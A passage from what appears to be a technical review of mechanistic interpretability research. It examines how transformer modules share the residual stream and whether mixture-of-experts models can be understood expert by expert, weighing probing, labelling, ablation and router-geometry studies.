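Checking the third condition requires a score for every possible reader. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed C from the weights for every writer and every later reader, including individual neurons, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Rotating the writer's subspace at random gives an average C² of exactly 1/d, so a typical chance value of C in GPT-2 Small is about 0.036.

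Heads were far from random in how they shared the stream. A head can affect a later head's queries, its keys or the content it copies. Averaged over these three routes, 70–89% of head pairs, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many were coupled more strongly than chance, but others were avoidant, meaning their subspaces were closer to orthogonal than random ones would be. On the route through copied content, avoidance was more common than coupling in all seven models. In GPT-2 Small, 65% of pairs were avoidant on this route and 25% were strongly coupled. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a similar mixture in what heads read. Two heads overlapped with a head that attends to the previous token about as much as random subspaces would, while others overlapped with it much less.

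Training produces this separation, since untrained models were at chance level. In checkpoints from two Pythia models, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand training steps. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing until training ended. This is the best evidence here against the idea that modules spread their writes indiscriminately over the stream.

An avoidant reader still receives some signal, though less than chance would predict, so avoidance does not amount to privacy. The number of standard deviations measures how certain the difference is, not how large it is. Many heads in the first two layers also write signals that a large number of later heads read. The map shows only which connections the weights permit, not which ones carry information on real text.

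In one experiment, Wang found extensive sharing between modules. Wang pooled the read and write matrices of all the heads and identified two directions that many heads use and that relate strongly to position. For the Pythia models, Wang also needed activations to choose them. Deleting them from the stream removed 82–96% of six models' ability to copy from a repeated sequence, whereas deleting two random directions had almost no effect.

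But the deletion also damaged predictions on ordinary text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing 2 of the 4,096 dimensions raised the loss by 8.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats in total. A large part of the model evidently depends on those two dimensions, so they are far from a private channel.

### Subspaces for parts of the data

A stream can also be divided by what it represents, without any part belonging to a particular module. Suppose a text depends on two hidden factors, each in one of three states, and the model tracks how likely each state is. A joint representation needs a probability for each of the nine combinations, which makes eight free numbers because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation keeps a separate list of three probabilities for each factor, in two orthogonal subspaces. Each list has two free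 numbers, for a total of four. If the factors are independent given the tokens so far, multiplying entries from the two lists recovers all nine joint probabilities.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers learn joint or factored representations. The training data came from five hidden processes with three latent dimensions each, whose outputs were combined at every step into one of 432 tokens. A token's number did not reveal which outputs it combined. A joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the 120-dimensional stream of a four-layer transformer. That stream is too narrow for the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

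The researchers found each process's subspace by varying that process's outputs while holding the other four fixed. The subspaces became nearly orthogonal during training. Counted separately, they needed 14 dimensions, but together they spanned 12. The table of starting vectors already contained this division, before any head or feed-forward block had acted.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which breaks the independence of the five processes. A genuine token is informative about all five and a random one about none, so uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others. A factored representation then discards useful information. The models' representations still compressed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps at every noise level. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the factored form. With heavier noise, they later expanded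 into more dimensions, and the models recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Training can favour separation even when separation reduces accuracy, at least in small networks whose data divide cleanly into parts. Shai and colleagues already knew the true factors when they identified the subspaces from activations. They didn't assign any subspace to particular modules.

Nobody knows the true factors of ordinary text, so Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, searched GPT-2 Small for subspaces without specifying any factors. They assumed that features come in groups whose members exclude one another. For instance, the previous token may be "the" or "under", but never both. Because members of a group never occur together, they can overlap with little interference, as with the three features 120 degrees apart. Features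 from different groups do occur together, so training should make them closer to perpendicular.

In a simple example, one group of three features lies in a horizontal plane and another group lies along the vertical axis. Each stream vector combines one feature from each group. The vectors fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, and each has close neighbours, but they scatter when projected onto a vertical plane. To use this difference, the method rotates the stream vectors and splits their coordinates into blocks, choosing the rotation that brings each vector as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. It then merges blocks that remain statistically dependent. The method uses only activations, not any module's weights.

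To test the blocks, Huang and Hahn ran the model on two inputs that differed in one piece of information, copied one block from one run into the other, and measured the change in output. If one block holds the information, it should account for most of the effect. They summarised the effects across blocks with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. They regard values above 0.6 as good. The best alternative method built its blocks from clusters of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features.

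| Information changed | Layer, counting from 0 | Learned blocks | Learned blocks, per dimension | Feature clusters | Feature clusters, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
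| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The learned blocks and the feature clusters have similar raw scores on average, and the clusters score higher on two of the five tests. But a large block can have a large effect simply because it contains more of the stream. Once the effects are divided by block size, the learned blocks score higher on every test. In the test on years, replacing one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of valid answers by about 30 percentage points, while replacing any other block lowered it by no more than about 5.

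The contents of the blocks were less clearly divided. After layer 4, the method produced 11 blocks. The previous token, the position in the text, the topic, and repetition each had their own block. Five other blocks all covered nearby words in slightly different ways, and the remaining two had no clear interpretation.

The method also worked to some extent in two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. If a prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, a model can later repeat "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from memory. In the Qwen model, changing one block affected only the use of remembered facts, and changing another affected only the use of the context. Huang and Hahn did not know the underlying circuits, so they could not say exactly what the blocks represent.

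They did not determine which heads read from or write to each block. They also learned a separate division at each layer they studied, so the blocks do not yet form channels from one layer to another.

### How much of the premise survives

These studies rule out an extreme version of premise 4 (that modules use overlapping directions), in which everything in the stream mixes with everything else. Heads share some directions heavily and avoid others, and much of the remaining overlap may be between features that seldom occur together. But none of the studies established a channel that no other module uses.

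The separation they found is mostly by content, which is less useful for inspecting one module than separation by module would be. It could still help, because if the stream were reliably divided into labelled subspaces, someone could describe a head by the subspaces it reads from and writes to, using only the head's weights and the labels. But producing the labels would require activations from the whole model, and further training could make them outdated.

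Separate subspaces also barely weaken premise 5, because a module that reads two of them can combine their contents. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v come from orthogonal subspaces. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either one reduces the output to 0. The effect of the write that supplied u therefore depends on v, even if the stream keeps them completely separate. Normalisation also links separate subspaces, though more weakly.

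None of these models has experts. The measurements by Tian and colleagues suggest that experts share input directions, and the part of the stream that a router reads is a separate question. An expert also typically has many more neurons than a head has dimensions, so it can write to a much larger part of the stream. Unless the designers impose separate subspaces, there is less reason to expect them among experts than among heads.

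## Labelling experts one at a time

The main reason to hope that researchers can understand an expert by itself is that it runs on only a fraction of the tokens. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes about one in sixteen, whereas an ordinary feed-forward block processes all of them. Training could therefore specialize the expert in a few kinds of input, with each neuron representing fewer features.

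### Superposition in toy networks with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of 100 features, most of which are zero in any given input. The dense version compresses them into 20 hidden dimensions. The other versions divide the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, each with its own hidden layer, and a router picks one, two or five of them for each input.

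The measure of superposition was the number of features per dimension, where a fully represented feature counts as about one. A value above one means some features must overlap. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell towards one as the number of experts grew. Features that go to different experts never share a hidden layer, so they can't interfere there. But the dense network reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

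The paper attributes the cleaner experts to sparser routing. In this comparison, however, the number and size of the experts changed, while the active fraction stayed between a fifth and a quarter. Smaller experiments, with two or three features and one active expert, did vary the fraction, and their experts also generally showed less superposition than the dense network.

The toy networks also lack a narrow residual stream. Each feature has its own input and output coordinates, so features don't have to share dimensions in the space the experts read from and write to. Only the hidden layer inside each expert is narrow. The result is therefore not evidence about how experts' writes overlap in a transformer's narrow stream.

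Even in this simple setting, the feature an expert represents cleanly is a poor guide to when that expert runs. In 100 networks trained from an ordinary random start, each with ten experts of which one runs at a time, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented exactly one. An expert with one clean feature ran 67% of the time when only that feature was present, but only 18% of the time when other features were present too, because those features also affect the router's scores.

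### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues asked whether large language models show the same trend. They used k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a concept from a network's internal activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. The number of neurons the probe needs shows whether the concept has something close to its own neuron or is spread over dozens.

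For each concept, such as "this token is part of a LaTeX superscript", the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They scored every neuron j by

aⱼ = |average of hⱼ on positive tokens − average of hⱼ on negative tokens|,

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation. They kept the k neurons with the highest scores, trained a classifier on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of positives that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect probe scores 1. The study covered 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and the surface form of text, in six models with experts and six without. It tried every layer and, in the MoE models, every expert in every layer, and it reported the best result for each concept.

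The experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, whereas the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, clearly outperformed OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion, so total size does not explain the difference. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts per token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth, but higher than comparable dense models.

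Some of this advantage may come from picking the best of more candidates. OLMoE has 1,024 combinations of layer and expert to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. If every candidate were equally good and the scores differed only by independent random error, the best of 1,024 would exceed the average by about 3.2 standard errors, and the best of 32 by about 2.1. OLMoE also has three times as many neurons in total, about 1.05 million against 0.35 million, so it has more chances to contain a suitable one.

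The probes on experts also used only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues did this deliberately, to study what the expert itself represents, and they acknowledge that the router acts as a first coarse filter. But this filter leaves an average of only 625 of the 5,000 tokens per OLMoE expert, about 156 of them for testing, and it can change the balance between positives and negatives. If 90% of an expert's remaining tokens are positive, a probe that labels every token positive scores 0.95. They do not mention rebalancing. An expert's high score may therefore be partly due to the router's filtering, which a dense block does not have.

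Expert size could also explain the trend with sparsity. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and a Qwen3 expert has 768, so small experts may matter more than sparse routing.

These objections weaken the comparison but do not overturn it, because a difference that appears across several model families and all four groups of concepts is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. The comparison shows that many tested concepts have at least one clean neuron somewhere in the model, but the other million or so neurons could be much less clean. A probe also measures activations rather than writes, so its score does not show whether an expert's write directions overlap with those of other experts.

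### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues reason that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, the expert as a whole should have a job that one sentence can describe. To test this with automatic labels, they ran 2 million tokens of varied text through a model in 32-token snippets and kept the 40 snippets that contained each expert's largest writes. A language model read 20 of these snippets, along with the three tokens the expert promoted most when its writes were strongest, and wrote a label. In a separate step, the same language model received 10 of the remaining 20 snippets mixed with 10 from other experts in the layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

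The researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. A judge who accepts all 20 snippets would score 0.67, and one who accepts 8 of the 10 correct snippets and 2 incorrect ones would score 0.8.

This is impressive for a method that needs no extra trained network, but the label and its test are based on the same 40 snippets. An average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. A good score therefore shows that a short label can identify where the expert acts most strongly, but not what the expert does the rest of the time.

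A few striking examples can mislead the labeller, as the failures show. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes verbs after words such as "to" and "will". Its label specified verbs of "achievement and overcoming" because the snippets included words like "defeat" and "prevail". The judge then rejected ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label scored 0.18. Another label described an expert as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", but the expert also completes "jungle" from "j" and "Answers" from "An".

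Successful labels can also mislead. Herbst and colleagues measured how specialised experts are by sorting the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and comparing each expert's distribution over those clusters with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the two distributions are the same, and 1 means they don't overlap. They scored the tokens an expert receives and the tokens it promotes separately. The table gives the scores for three OLMoE experts, measured with 5,000 clusters.

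| Expert's label, shortened | Label's F1 score | Specialisation of tokens received | Specialisation of tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX environments | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Predicts role-playing-game terms | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names and places | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert has a perfect label, yet the mix of tokens it receives is close to the layer's average, which would be surprising if it ran only inside formulas. The role-playing expert mostly receives common connecting words such as "and" and "of", and its writes are largest when game vocabulary is likely to follow. In both cases the label describes what the expert writes much better than it describes when the expert runs. As a description of when the expert runs, "role-playing games" would be wrong for most of the tokens it processes.

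The third label scored 0.88 but is questionable for a different reason. When the researchers examined this expert more closely, they concluded that it detects letter patterns common in transliterated names. It promotes similar-looking fragments, such as "ahi" after "iy", and one of its top snippets contains the brand name "GuruFocus". The label describes where such patterns usually occur rather than what the expert computes.

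### Tracing an expert's write to the output

A label can fit an expert's largest writes even if those writes don't affect the model's predictions. Herbst and colleagues devised the trigger-target test to check whether they do. A language model used each expert's label to invent sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The team tested ten randomly chosen experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, counting from 0, on 20 sentences per expert.

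For each sentence, they ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution. The contribution of a write v to the logit of token t is approximately

N(v)·uₜ,

where uₜ is the unembedding vector for the token and N is a linear approximation of the final normalisation, fitted around the actual final stream vector. The method works because the stream is additive, which Herbst and colleagues call the key property behind attribution. Suppose one expert writes (3, 1), another writes (−1, 2), and the unembedding reads "room" along (1, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the two writes add 5 to the logit, 4 from the first expert and 1 from the second. The sum (2, 3) hides this split, but anyone who records the writes before the model adds them can compute it. The addition that blends the writes in the stream thus also makes it possible to assign each of them a share of the output.

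In most of the matched sentences, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word. It did not run at all on 80% of the control sentences, which were written for other experts in the same layer.

OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit at all is among the top eight. Ranking first is much stronger evidence. Under even routing, a randomly chosen expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so an 80% absence rate on the controls shows no special selectivity. The useful evidence is the contrast with the matched sentences, on which the labelled experts ran consistently. For these 30 experts, the labels did help to predict when an expert runs, at least in sentences written around the label.

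The test included no ablation, so it measured only the direct effect, which can differ considerably from the total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares the two for 45 modules of DeepMind's large model Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. Total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat". The two modules with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one attention head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes how attribution can also credit a module with a contribution that later modules remove from the stream. Among the tested experts, this matters most for those in layer 4, because eleven layers follow them.

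Herbst and colleagues say that the test captures the "true causal mechanics of the model", but attribution can't support a claim that strong. They are more cautious in their closing advice, which is to treat labels as tentative summaries and check them with ablations and unusual inputs, because labels can hide interactions between experts.

### Removing experts

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the active experts with the highest routing weights from a single layer of OLMoE and measured the change in loss at 500 token positions in ordinary text. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, removing only two raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

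They also recorded how far each removal moved the stream, which equals the size of the expert's write. In OLMoE, writes were 41 times as large in the last layer as in the first. Writes grew similarly in Qwen1.5-MoE, but its later experts were not correspondingly more important. So write size, which Herbst and colleagues used to find an expert's most influential moments, is an uncertain guide to influence.

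The labels could still be correct, because an expert that hardly matters on average could be indispensable in the rare sentences that its label describes. The natural next experiment would be to remove each labelled expert on those sentences, which neither study did.

Such redundancy also complicates a more optimistic finding from *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeekMoE. This model picks 6 of 64 experts per token and also has two shared experts that always run. Using only the picked expert with the highest weight raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only about 5%. Inspection would be much easier if one expert supplied most of each layer's output. But when Engmann and colleagues kept only the lowest-weighted expert in an early or middle layer of OLMoE, that also did little harm. The models differ, and changing one layer is milder than changing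 all of them. Still, a model can do without five of its six picked experts even if the sixth doesn't normally supply most of the output.

*MoE Lens* also reports cosine similarities as high as 0.95 between the top expert's output and the output of all six, but the researchers added the same incoming stream vector to both before comparing them. This can make even opposite outputs look similar. For example, the outputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions, but after adding an incoming vector of (10, 0) to each, their cosine similarity is 0.98. The loss figures are therefore the better evidence.

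Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed groups of experts from Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They used routing data to pick 16 experts for each of six subjects: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt its own subject more than removing random experts did, and hurt related subjects at most a third as much. Only the Arabic group passed the strict version of the test. Removing this group raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic text and by 0.43 on English, the next most affected language. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy on general questions as well as on mathematics.

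Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects, so they would not necessarily expect a mathematics module. The test was also coarse, because it masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although experts that share a number across layers have no built-in connection. The test is stronger evidence against inferring an expert's role from routing data than against labelling experts individually.

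### Comparing what reaches the stream

Cleaner experts might produce a cleaner stream. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) looked for such differences in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two five-layer models, one with experts and one without, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models had the same number of active parameters. They then compared the outputs of the models' third layers using a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes two models' activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has a vector in each model, and the lengths of the two vectors indicate which model uses the feature.

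The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 that belonged mainly to the MoE model. The researchers conclude that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialised features. The counts fit the claim that it learns fewer features. The claim that they are more specialised is harder to reconcile with the data, because the features specific to the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, while those specific to the dense model were active less often. The study did not examine what the features respond to.

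The counts may also depend on the method. In a first attempt, many features that the crosscoder classed as shared had unrelated directions in the two models. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated the overlap, then forced some features to have the same direction in both models. But the stream's axes are arbitrary, so nothing makes two separately trained models store the same feature along the same direction.

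Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that the feed-forward output of a standard MoE model was less readable than that of a dense one. They had a language model describe individual coordinates of this output in 19-layer models, then tested the descriptions on new text. After a correction for descriptions that would also fit other coordinates, the dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE model 0.268. The comparison covers one trained model of each type, and features need not line up with coordinates, but the result is a reason not to assume that clean neurons inside experts make the combined output easier to read.

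### Experts with a single neuron

If each expert still contains too much, designers can shrink it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used one neuron per expert in an eight-layer model with 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert reads the stream along one direction, applies a nonlinear function and writes along one fixed direction. We can therefore tell from the weights what an expert writes, except for the size and sign, which can vary.

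Ternovtsii and Bilak multiplied each expert's write direction by the unembedding and read the ten words it promoted most. About 15% of the 8,192 experts had one clear theme, such as European capitals. Another 8% read one concept and wrote a different one, 12% mostly promoted very frequent tokens and formatting debris, and the remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but an expert with one write direction can still affect several concepts, because many features in a crowded stream overlap with that direction.

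Ablation supported the label in some of the clear cases. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, and blocking one expert for words about time lowered their probability by 34%. Blocking random experts had no effect. These are total effects, so they are better evidence than attribution scores for module-level interpretability. But for two other categories, blocking the labelled expert changed almost nothing, because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts. Knowing what those experts write would not have been enough to predict this.

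Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also removed the nonlinear function. Each expert is then a linear neuron with a read vector rᵢ and a write vector wᵢ, and the layer adds

Σᵢ gᵢ (rᵢ·x) wᵢ

to the stream, where i runs over the few neurons that the router selects. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters run on each token. The simplification did not cost performance. At equal training compute, these models matched or outperformed designs with larger experts, and restoring a nonlinear function raised perplexity from 18.2 to at least 20.6.

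Although an expert could hardly be simpler than a single neuron, Schug studied the whole set of neurons that run together in a layer, along with their weights gᵢ, rather than labelling neurons one by one. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug looked up which other positions in the text used similar sets. The set for "dog" resembled the sets for other animals, and the set for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning.

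Schug also tested how these sets affect simple associations, such as the one between "turtle" and "slow". The model processed a prompt like "The turtle was" using the router's selections and weights from a prompt about a different noun. Replacing them in one layer had a limited effect on the predicted adjective, while replacing them in all four layers had a much larger effect. The association therefore depended on neurons in several layers acting together.

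## What routers read and whether expert paths are better units

A label for an expert has to cover every token the router sends there, so the label's length depends on what the router responds to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routers sort tokens by where their vectors lie in the residual stream, and that the resulting groups need not match any human category.

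### Why similar vectors reach similar experts

Expert i's score is sᵢ = Gᵢ·x + bᵢ, with Gᵢ for its row of the router matrix. For two tokens with vectors x and y, the constant bᵢ cancels, and the two scores differ by

Gᵢ·(x − y).

This difference cannot exceed ‖Gᵢ‖ ‖x − y‖, so two tokens with nearby vectors get similar scores for every expert. Wang and colleagues tighten the bound by giving most weight to the directions in which stream vectors actually vary. If Π is the projection onto those directions, then

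‖G(x − y)‖ ≤ ‖GΠ‖ ‖Π(x − y)‖ + ‖G(I − Π)(x − y)‖.

The last term is small when Π covers nearly all of the variation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores were far smaller than even the tighter bound allows, so the bound explains the tendency but does not predict its size.

Similar scores also do not guarantee the same experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one. For example, if k = 2 and the scores are 3, 2 and 1.9, the third expert replaces the second when the second score falls by 0.06 and the third rises by 0.06.

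Wang and colleagues call similarity in the stream "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their measurements on pairs of tokens in five models support only sufficiency. Pairs with nearby vectors had similar router scores, but so did some pairs with distant vectors. This is expected because a router in these models has at most 128 rows and the stream has thousands of dimensions, so two vectors can differ greatly in directions that don't affect the scores.

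### What load balancing adds

Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few favourite experts. Many models therefore train with a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. Wang and colleagues worked out its effect in a simplified setting. They write each stream vector as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ averages to zero. While the scores are small, the softmax function that turns them into probabilities is nearly linear, and the average probability of expert e over all tokens is about

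1/N + (Gₑ·μ − m)/N,

where N is the number of experts and m is the average of Gₑ·μ over them. The loss is lowest when every expert gets 1/N, which requires Gₑ·μ to be the same for every expert. The shared part of the stream then raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on the choice.

For example, suppose two experts have router rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and μ = (0, 5). The shared part μ adds 5 to the first expert's score and nothing to the second's, so the first expert gets nearly every token. If training changes the second row to (−1, 1), μ adds 5 to both scores, and a token's first coordinate determines which expert gets it. On this account, a router responds to how a token differs from the average token, and a large part of the stream vector may not affect its choice.

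Trained models partly fit this account. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a loss, the stream vectors within a text become more alike with depth. After layer 11, the router's scores do not become more alike in the same way, and its weights align less with the direction the vectors share. Trinity-Mini balances its experts without the loss, and its router does not suppress the shared direction. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser, and its stream vectors did not become more alike, so the comparison cannot isolate the loss as the cause.

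### Expert use that resists interpretation

Even if routing follows the geometry of the stream, experts could be easy to interpret, provided the geometry groups tokens as a person would. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 math contest questions. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and recorded which experts processed them. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. To measure the overlap between two sets, they divided the number of experts in both by the number in either.

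The overlap was about 60% both for two different models' solutions to the same question and for one model's solutions to two different questions. It was much higher only when one model had answered the same question repeatedly. So the author of a text affected the choice of experts about as much as the question did.

The 60% figure means little by itself. The expected overlap would be about 67% if each set contained a random 80% of the experts, and about 33% if each contained a random half. The comparison between the conditions is the informative result. Because all the questions came from one contest, this result doesn't rule out experts that respond to mathematics in general. Wang and colleagues did find differences on a coarser scale. Texts from a mathematical collection and from the general web had less similar stream vectors than texts within either collection, and less similar texts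 tended to use less similar experts.

Expert use can also change when a model switches from reading a prompt to writing an answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model read them. The patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but rose substantially once the text included answers. They suspect that gpt-oss-20b's fixed format for opening an answer moves the final layers towards the same state at the end of every prompt. They saw no comparable convergence in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't use that reasoning format.

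These results matter for labelling because Herbst and colleagues chose their examples from 32-token snippets of existing text. An expert in gpt-oss-20b that is idle while the model reads could be important when the model answers, and those snippets might not reveal this.

### Experts as unions of fine-grained features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) offers a more specific reason why experts are hard to label. Text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. *RouterInterp* proposes that each expert handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated features. If the features were related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, a label like "medicine" would be adequate.

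Researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features and, for each expert, found the 20 features that best predicted when it runs. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert covers a single coherent domain, and into about 16.6 if the features are a random selection. The average was 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, so an expert's features are more closely related than chance would predict but far from forming one topic. One description covered both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

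Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Preprocessor directives and spices rarely occur in the same context, so one expert can store both with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute. A small training batch contains only a few subjects, but the balancing loss still spreads its tokens over all the experts, which forces tokens on the same subject into different experts.

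The first reason also resolves an apparent conflict with the probing results for neurons inside experts. An expert could have one neuron that responds only to preprocessor directives and another that responds only to spices, so that each neuron has one meaning even though the expert as a whole has two.

However, sorting an expert's top examples by meaning may overstate their variety. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE whose top examples include parts of "upnp", "upholstered" and "Wehrmacht". The expert runs on tokens that follow prefixes such as "up", "off" and "we", so a fairly short description of form covers its inputs. Because the words are unrelated in meaning, counting semantic clusters would misclassify an expert like this as a union of unrelated features.

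### Splitting the stream at the router

Since a router measures only a few directions, one can separate the part of the stream vector that it measures from the rest. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, do this exactly, without training anything. The rows of G span a subspace of the stream with at most as many dimensions as there are experts. Let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis for this subspace, which the singular value decomposition of G supplies. Then P = VVᵀ projects onto the subspace, and

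x_vis = Px,  x_blind = x − Px.

The blind part is perpendicular to every row of G, so G x_blind = 0 and

Gx = G x_vis + G x_blind = G x_vis.

Changing the blind part leaves every score as it was. Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content".

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and a layer has two experts and runs one of them for each token. If the router's rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), its scores depend only on the first coordinate, so that coordinate is visible and the second is blind. Token A has the vector (2, 1) and token B has (2, −3). Both get the scores 2 and −2, so both go to expert 1 with the same weight.

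Expert 1 still receives the whole vector. Suppose it consists of one neuron that applies a ReLU to the second coordinate and writes the result back to that coordinate. For token A it writes (0, 1), and for token B it writes nothing. Both tokens get the same router scores, but the expert's input and output differ. The visible part determines the choice of expert, but the expert's write can depend on both parts, so a full description of the visible part would explain when an expert acts but leave open what it writes.

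In the six models that Ye and colleagues studied, the visible part is a small fraction of the stream:

| Model | Dimensions of the stream | Experts per layer | Largest possible visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |

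Even this small part contains something that does not affect the router's choice. The rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) from the load-balancing example span the whole plane, so the split counts both coordinates as visible, but the second coordinate adds the same amount to both scores. Labzin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average row from every row before they split the stream. This removes at most one dimension. If load balancing works as Wang and colleagues describe, however, the shared part of the stream produces equal scores for every expert, and it can be large in deep layers. That one dimension could then account for much of the visible part's length without affecting any choice.

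Normalisation adds a smaller complication for anyone who splits the stream before it into the part the router reads and the part it doesn't. A larger unread part makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the differences between the experts' scores. This brings the experts' weights closer together and, if the router also adds constants to the scores, can change which experts it selects.

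### How the blind part can predict routing

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part of the stream to predict which expert would get the highest score, both at the current layer and at the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

| What the probe reads | Top expert at the current layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

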